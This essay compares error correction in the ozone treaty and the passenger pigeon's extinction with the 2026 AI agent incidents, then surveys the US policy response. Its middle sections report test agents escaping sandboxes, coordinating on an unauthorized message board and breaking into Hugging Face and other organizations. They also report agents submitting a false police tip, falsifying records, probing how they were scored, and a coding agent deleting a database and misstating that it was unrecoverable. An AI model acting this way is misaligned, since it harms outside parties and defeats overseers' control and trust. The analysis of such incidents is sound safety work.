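The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any ozone loss. A few other countries did the same, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The thinning had begun in the late 1970s. A NASA satellite had measured it too, but the processing software flagged such low values as probable errors.

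The theory was right that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, but it had not predicted a hole over Antarctica. The reactions responsible take place on icy clouds that form in the polar winter, and chemists worked them out only after Farman's report.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, 28 months after that report and 13 years after the original warning. They acted before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole. The research flights that provided the best evidence were still under way that month. The first version required rich countries to cut CFCs by only half, which would have let chlorine in the stratosphere keep rising. But the treaty allowed its members to tighten existing limits without ratifying a new agreement, and by 1992 they had turned the cut into a phaseout, with a 1996 deadline for rich countries. Poorer countries received more time and a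 fund to help pay for the change.

### When the ozone layer will recover

The latest ozone assessment published in full dates from 2022. According to the summary in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remain in place. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

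The ozone layer recovers slowly because the gases that deplete it stay in the atmosphere for so long. CFC-12, once the standard refrigerant in cars, lasts about 100 years on average, so its concentration takes about 69 years to halve even with no new emissions. According to WMO, ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have declined by only a third since about 2000, measured against the levels before the hole appeared.

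The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was among the five or so weakest since 1992, with a peak deficit of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributed this to the weather and said that long-term recovery was still on track. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. The same article dates the hole's recovery to the 2070s, somewhat later than the 2022 assessment did.

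The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators expected this use to shrink and to leak very little. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that found the use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent escapes, not the assumed 0.5 percent. The study estimates that these leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, to about 2073. That date must use a different measure of recovery from the 2040 date, so the length of the delay is more useful.

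Enforcing the treaty depends on measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it should have, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the excess CFC-11 to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Many other regions have no such stations nearby. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the treaty's members discussed building more stations, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree. They did agree on $695 million for the treaty's fund for 2027–2029. The secretariat says 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances have already been phased out.

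### Why one correction came in time

Sunlight continually makes new ozone from oxygen. CFCs damage neither the sunlight nor the oxygen, so the ozone layer recovers on its own once the chlorine is gone. New pigeons could come only from living pigeons, so by killing them, hunters also destroyed the population's means of recovery.

The number of people who had to change also differed greatly. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so inspectors did not have to watch every refrigerator owner. The pigeon trade had hundreds of professional netters, and anyone with a gun could join in.

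Pigeon meat and CFCs both had substitutes, but only DuPont could make money from the switch. It could sell the replacements for CFCs, while diners who ate chicken instead of pigeon left the netters without a living. DuPont still fought regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. Some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to limit those too, in a 2016 amendment.

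The number of years matters less than how far the damage has gone when people respond. Roughly three decades passed between the Wisconsin nesting and the last wild pigeons, and two decades between Molina and Rowland's warning and the phaseout in rich countries. But the chemists gave their warning early in the damage, while the laws that could have saved the pigeon came at the end.

| Test | The passenger pigeon | The ozone layer |
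|---|---|---|
| Bounded | For society, yes. For the species, no | Yes, but only because production stopped |
| Reversible | No | For the layer, over several decades. For people who developed skin cancer, often not |
| Visible | Poorly. Many people thought the birds had moved | Yes, in theory from 1974, though the hole went unnoticed for several years |
| Corrected before a worse one | Not for the pigeon. For some other birds, yes | Yes |
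| Leaves the corrector intact | Yes | Yes |

Whether the ozone layer passes the boundedness test depends on what would have happened without the treaty. In 2009, Newman and colleagues simulated that world, with CFC production growing by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

AI agents resemble both cases. A few companies make the most capable models, so a rule that binds them reaches most users, as with CFCs. But controlling agents that run on freely downloadable models would be closer to policing the pigeon netters.

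### Wildavsky's defense of trial and error

Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree about whether societies should wait for errors or prevent them. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that a technology be guaranteed against error before anyone tries it. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

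His first premise is that people learn from mistakes and that early versions of anything are unreliable, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. He adds that doing nothing is also risky, because the hazards of existing technology continue. People can imagine endless dangers, but few have occurred, so a society that guards against every imaginable danger will use up the resources it needs when something unexpected happens. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, describes the alternative as large numbers of people making small forays into the unknown. Some of them get hurt, but the rest learn where the danger lies.

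Wildavsky used the term "resilience" for the capacity to recover from unexpected trouble, and contrasted it with anticipation, which tries to prevent the trouble. According to an Econlib article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, anticipation requires people to know what kind of harm to expect, how probable it is and what remedy would work without making things worse. Resilience needs less foresight, but it needs wealth, knowledge and organization that people can redirect to problems nobody predicted.

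In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm rather than rely on recovering from it, and the 1979 letter says that it should guard against "the most likely or most dangerous" evils. He also wanted variety, and wrote that if nuclear power were about to dominate the energy supply, he would want to limit it so that one error could not affect everything.

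The best reply to Wildavsky is that general resources cannot repair every loss. America was far richer in 1914 than in 1857, and its wealth could not buy one breeding pair of pigeons. Growth may also make a society less resilient. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that efficient technologies often remove backups and make each system depend on many others. If a system needs all of its N parts, and part i fails with probability F_i, independently of the rest, its chance of failing is

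1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2) … (1 − F_N)

If each outside service had a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, a farm that relied on three of them would fail in about 6 percent of years, and a farm that relied on thirty would fail in about 45 percent. Manheim acknowledges that good design can prevent this, as it has in computer networks, but designers must plan for it, which is a form of anticipation.

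### Bostrom on errors that are final

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover ("endurable") or not ("terminal"). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

Bostrom argues that people formed their habits of managing risk through disasters that occurred many times, such as epidemics, droughts, wars and industrial accidents, and that humanity as a whole recovered from all of them. He thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from asteroids and comets, so neither evolution nor culture has prepared people for them. People also can't learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. He concludes that societies must foresee such dangers and make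 the sacrifices needed to prevent them, and warns that markets may supply too little prevention because everyone benefits from it, including those who don't pay for it.

Wildavsky's point about knowledge is the strongest reply. Bostrom counts something as a risk if people cannot rule it out at the time. His example is the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which later proved physically impossible. By that standard, opponents of almost any invention could describe a catastrophe and demand that its inventors stop. Stopping would mean losing the invention's benefits, and a government strong enough to enforce such demands everywhere could itself make an irreversible mistake.

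Bostrom has a partial answer. Physicists on the bomb project feared that the atmosphere could burn, but they calculated whether it could instead of abandoning the project. People can also learn from milder versions of some disasters, such as the small meteors he mentions, although he says that most serious existential risks have no precedent. The disagreement is therefore narrower. Both would guard against the most dangerous errors, but Wildavsky puts the burden of proof on those who want to prevent an activity, while Bostrom would act on weaker evidence when the loss would be final.

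The passenger pigeon's extinction partly supports both Bostrom and Wildavsky. Bostrom lists threats to biodiversity among the endurable risks and notes that an estimated 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct, so by his classification humanity easily survived this error. Wildavsky could add that Americans learned from it and protected other birds. But the trade hunted the pigeon's whole population at once, and the species died out. Many small trials would have meant hunting some flocks and sparing others, which nobody had the authority to arrange.

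The early history of CFCs fits Wildavsky's argument, and their later history fits Bostrom's. In 1930, a rule requiring proof of harmlessness would have kept poisonous refrigerants in kitchens without protecting the ozone layer, since nobody suspected a danger to it. By 1987 governments knew what kind of harm to expect and had a workable remedy, so the conditions for anticipation were largely in place. If they had waited for skin cancer rates to rise, decades of further damage would have been unavoidable because the gases last so long in the atmosphere.

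### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it. If 1,000 societies each face up to ten crises, and each crisis has a 10 percent chance of destroying the society it strikes, about 349 societies will survive all ten. A historian in any of them will find a record of ten crises and ten recoveries, as if crises were harmless. Someone who could study all 1,000 societies would count about 6,500 crises and 650 collapses, and would correctly put the risk at 10 percent per crisis.

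The history of markets has some of this bias. The people who cite it mostly live in countries whose institutions recovered, and they point to Britain and the United States more often than to Germany in 1933. Historians can still study the German case because the rest of the world survived to record it. They can correct the bias for failures that stay within one country, but not for failures that would have ended everyone's history and left no record. A society would also usually see a long series of recoveries before a final disaster, as the calculation for irrecoverable failures showed.

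People who survive a failure may not notice how close they came to disaster. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, explained in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. If industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. He concluded that humanity had been "extremely lucky". The treaty is a good example of correction, but its success also depended on engineers in the 1920s choosing CFCs for reasons unrelated to ozone.

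A danger can be real even if it has never appeared, because chance may not have produced it yet. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) illustrates this with ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes every ocean it touches. Nielsen argues that ice-nine could be possible even though it has not formed by chance and killed everyone. Water molecules can take so many arrangements that chance has tried almost none of them in billions of years, whereas someone who understood water could search directly for the dangerous ones. Similarly, the record of markets covers only the strategies and institutions that people happened to try, and AI agents that search deliberately for profitable strategies could soon find others.

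## The AI agent incidents of 2026: size, damage and detection

The most serious known AI agent incident of 2026 resulted from a deliberate search for winning strategies. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. Some of the agents being tested got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They did little lasting damage, but OpenAI took nine days to discover that the attackers were its own agents. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched its records and found four intrusions by its own models, one of which had happened seven months earlier.

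### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and use a software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents came to share a message board that nobody had authorized. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

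The main attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production servers that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account at another company to store material.

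OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The dates below come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and decide not to stop it |
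| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| July 19 | A third alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
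| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face detected the attack within five days of its start. On July 17, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies then realized that they were investigating the same event.

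The detection lag was therefore nine days from the attack and 69 days from the first message. OpenAI staff had seen important parts of the problem in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

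OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, but could not say why so many ended at once. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to part of them on July 19, which set off the alert. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected machines. By July 23 it believed it had shut down every version of the model, but it found another on July 29. An outside authority would find it even harder than a model's owner to locate every running copy.

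The agents did not set out to harm Hugging Face. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some of them were impossible because the flaw named in the task could not be used to break in. Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their work would be judged, since they already had a way to produce the answers. They also misunderstood the scoring, so the attack could not have improved their results.

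The agents' cooperation on the message board partly resembled the spontaneous order Friedrich Hayek described. Without anyone designing the system, the agents divided the work, traded expertise for help, and developed conventions for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. This order drew on more knowledge than any one agent had. But most of its rules served the participants and gave outsiders little protection. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data, but they did not prevent it. Hayek's warning that regular behavior need not produce a beneficial order applies here, although all the agents had one owner and formed no market.

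METR's report is the best independent check on OpenAI's account, but its scope was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at July 7 to 13. They had about 1,300 transcripts, relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them and missed a small share of the activity. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR also admitted that in some editing decisions it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outside investigators. It had no authority to demand access, so it depended on OpenAI's consent.

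### How long other incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were able to do this because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran tests for it, had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor the three organizations had noticed the access until that week. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the earliest case to April.

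The first search also missed a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set where it had wrongly assumed the model had no internet access (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic then searched for less serious incidents and disclosed several on October 9. In one, a model had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and submitted a false report of seeing someone near the scene. A spam filter caught the report before any detective read it. Anthropic believes the model was producing sample text, not trying to mislead anyone, and acknowledged that the model's instructions had not prohibited submitting forms. The police, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model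 submits false homicide tip* (2026), called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic's models also filed 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, all were incomplete and officials processed none. News reports disagree about the dates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) puts one application in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025. The government learned of the oldest application about five months after it was filed if the first account is right, or about 14 months after if the second is. Most accounts of the disclosure either support 2026 or give no other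 year.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected party or the public learned of it | Longest time from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face found it by July 16 | 5 days |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April onward | Late July | Late July | Almost 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | September 9 at the latest | About 8 months |
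| Incident at Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | | September 10 | 84 days |
| False murder tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 81 days |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | October 8 | About 5 months, if all date from 2026 |

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system, and the date of September 10 is when the government heard of the incident.

Most of the delay in Philadelphia came from detection. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and another 9 to tell the police, so a duty to report incidents at once would have shortened the 81-day delay by at most 9 days. Faster detection would have helped far more. Stock exchanges hear about failures from traders who lose money, but the developers could not rely on complaints because nobody was waiting for the result of a test on random web pages.

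Google and Meta have reported similar incidents, according to *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article based partly on the Washington Post's reporting. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that OpenAI's agents interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce also recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's site by agents that probably came from OpenAI. This detection by an outsider matters because the other discoveries depended largely on companies searching records that only they could see.

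### How often agents misbehave

A count of incidents means little without the number of runs in which an incident could have occurred. Few developers publish that number, and the published rates differ enormously.

| Evidence | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 3 break-ins | About 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 break-ins | About 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
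| UK AI Security Institute, July | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 | 1 in 12 |

The first search covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought a model might have reached the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the figure of 481 million, which probably includes a great many runs in which a model had neither the means nor a reason to break into anything. The first search's smaller denominator is a better guide to how dangerous such tests are, but that search missed an incident, so its rate may be too low.

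For its tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. It counted 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the 122 runs. The institute published the results on August 4, so the detection lag was a few weeks at most. The tests show what a capable model may do with few restraints, but not how often the version sold to customers would do the same.

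Safeguards seem to make a large difference. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI repeated the tests with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI sells the product and already knew about the situation it was testing, but the result is still a good reason not to apply the institute's rate of 1 in 12 to ordinary use.

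A rate that seems negligible in a laboratory could also produce many incidents in an economy of agents. If a million agents a day (an invented figure) ran tasks as risky as those in Anthropic's first search, a rate of 1 in 47,000 would mean about 21 break-ins a day.

### Failures outside the laboratory

Agents working for customers have also failed, usually in more ordinary ways. In December 2025 a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, was down for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions and said that the outage affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region. Both explanations can be true, because the agent could do the damage only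 because someone had given it the permissions.

Five months earlier, a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. The agent also told him that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it. People noticed both failures quickly because they were using the systems that broke, and both failures were reversible because someone could rebuild those systems.

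None of these events happened in an AI agent ecosystem as defined at the start, where agents with many different owners trade or compete. The attack on Hugging Face came closest, because hundreds of agents cooperated and exchanged favors. But OpenAI owned all of them, kept most of their transcripts and could switch them off. In a real market, many companies would each hold some of the records, and some would have reason to hide them. The agents that failed might also belong to a firm with no security team.

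### Did the developers learn?

In August, according to its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until August 28 and, for models it intended to release, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. That month OpenAI also isolated its test systems more strictly and began monitoring the reasoning of all its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also began rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible, which addresses one of the main causes of the July attack.

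Anthropic suspended cybersecurity tests by outside companies and the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. It acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied on a single layer of defense. After the October disclosures, it restricted internet access during tests and added software to detect the behavior it had found. According to PJ Media, Anthropic said the software blocked the known cases when the company repeated them. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and known cases are easier to block than new ones.

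On September 20, about three weeks after OpenAI's largest run restarted, an agent in training again got past the company's internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reports that OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25, the company had also paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to agents' visits to government websites that summer. News came three days later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization.

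OpenAI got much better at detection and response but did not prevent a recurrence. In the spring and summer it needed more than two months to understand what its agents were doing. In September it disclosed a far smaller incident within five days and stopped work on a wider scale. It also shelved a model that had failed a test, which is better evidence of learning than a promise because it meant giving up a product. But the agent had again reached the internet from a system that was supposed to prevent this, after weeks of work on that problem.

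The companies may have acted before they understood what caused the incidents. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should examine whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the planned fixes address that cause. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks. Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, made a similar criticism of Anthropic in October and asked it to look more deeply into the causes. Anthropic has not published the total number of incidents it found, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are becoming rarer.

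In December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had postponed its next large run of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January 2027. It also reported that the company would wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. This wait gives testers time to find problems before a model starts work, though two weeks is much shorter than most detection lags in 2026.

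### Near misses or luck

Aaron Wildavsky's defense of trial and error fits much of this history. The failures were small enough to survive, and they taught developers things they had not worked out in advance. One company's disclosure led another to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune said the agent behaved with some caution and "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, developers learned from the 2026 incidents with little damage, while the agents could not yet do much worse.

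The other reading is that circumstances kept the damage small. The attack on Hugging Face wound down when runs ended, a week before OpenAI intervened. A spam filter stopped the false murder tip, and the visa applications failed because the forms were incomplete. Many developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so destructive agents with the same access could have tried to tamper with files that many others use. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

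Ten harmless incidents would be weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, just as ten recoveries did not show that crises were harmless in the survivorship example. Even if each incident had a 26 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, all ten would still end harmlessly about 5 percent of the time. By the same 5 percent standard, 100 harmless incidents would be much stronger evidence, ruling out any chance above about 3 percent per incident. These calculations assume that the incidents are independent and that the agents stay the same, but the agents are becoming more capable.

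| Test | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's break-ins and false submissions | AWS outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Yes, but partly because the runs happened to end | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible | Mostly. Hugging Face could replace stolen keys, but nobody can recall copied data | Mostly | Yes, within 13 hours |
| Visible | To Hugging Face within days. OpenAI missed earlier signs for weeks | Poorly. Some cases went unnoticed for months | Yes |
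| Corrected before a worse one | So far. The incident of September 20 was smaller | So far, though nobody outside can check the fixes | No larger failure of the same kind is known |
| Leaves the corrector intact | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence supports Wildavsky's reading for developers' own laboratories, where a company can read the transcripts, stop the agents and withdraw the model. It gives much less reason to expect failures in a market of independent agents to be as mild. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If agents running on a downloaded model carried out such an attack, the victim could still detect it, but no developer would have the transcripts needed to explain it or be able to switch off every copy.

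## The government response to the 2026 incidents and its speed

Developers changed their own procedures within weeks of the July attack on Hugging Face, but governments have been slower. By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Congress had passed no law in response, and the Trump administration was relying on promises from the companies. Because the response is unfinished, nobody can yet judge it by its outcome, as people do with the responses to the 1929 crash and Enron.

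### From the July bills to the December deadline

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | Proposed, in committee |
| September 29 | Opponents block an AI bill in the Senate | Not law |
| September 29 | President Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary |
| October 4 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Advisory |
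| Mid-October | The Force tells AI companies to report incidents promptly | No legal duty behind it |
| October 16 | Three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) issue recommended practices | Voluntary |
| November 3 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | New Congress meets in January |
| November 19 | Sponsors outline the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed |
| December 2–3 | Sponsors publish the SAFE draft, and a senator introduces the MONITOR Act | Proposed |
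| December 3 | The accord's signatories agree to hire outside auditors by December 31 | Voluntary |

The first bills came two days after OpenAI's disclosure because their sponsors had started work before it. The FRONTIER Act was based on a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published on June 4. That draft already required large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress.

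Progress then slowed. Over the summer, a House committee approved eleven other bills taken from the same draft, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the majority leader and two colleagues were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. One of the three, Ted Cruz, had canceled a committee session before the August recess to focus on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators left for the elections without advancing a broad AI package (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

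The administration responded with a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Trump had called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, has until about mid-February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents "will not be tolerated", but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. Jay Clayton, who is the director of national intelligence and leads the Force, said it was considering mandatory reporting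 (MeriTalk, 2026). Until someone with the power to make reporting mandatory does so, a company that reports late risks the government's displeasure but not a fine under this policy.

New deadlines made the accord more specific in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for these controls are due a month later, and a board committee at each company "will aim" to meet by then.

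If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have auditors 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure, sooner than any pending bill could require. But the accord is "nonbinding", according to a description quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so the government has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor, and each company hires its own auditor, as Enron did.

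### What the December bills would do

The elections improved the prospects for a law. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need votes from some Republican senators and probably Trump's signature, because they are four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

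*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main proposals for regulating frontier models, the most capable AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
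| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Main requirement | Meet government safety standards | Get approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |

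The SAFE draft goes furthest. Its tests would apply before a company used a model internally as well as before it sold one, which matters because the July attack came from a company's own testing. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and require people to oversee AI systems that help build new ones. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but say its biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law.

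None of this is close to becoming law. On December 4, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, and lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state rules.

### Rules that were already on the books

The binding rules all predate the attack or owe nothing to it.

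| Rule | Main duty | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models and, for the most capable, manage risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Meet safety requirements in areas such as hiring and credit | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
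| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reporting | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual independent audits | 2028 |

Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules, gives the dates for the states. The EU's high-risk duties, its largest set of AI duties, were originally due to start in August 2026. The law that postponed them took effect on July 27, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the National Law Review. Legislators had agreed on the delay before they knew of the July attack, the year's most serious incident, so the delay was not a response to it.

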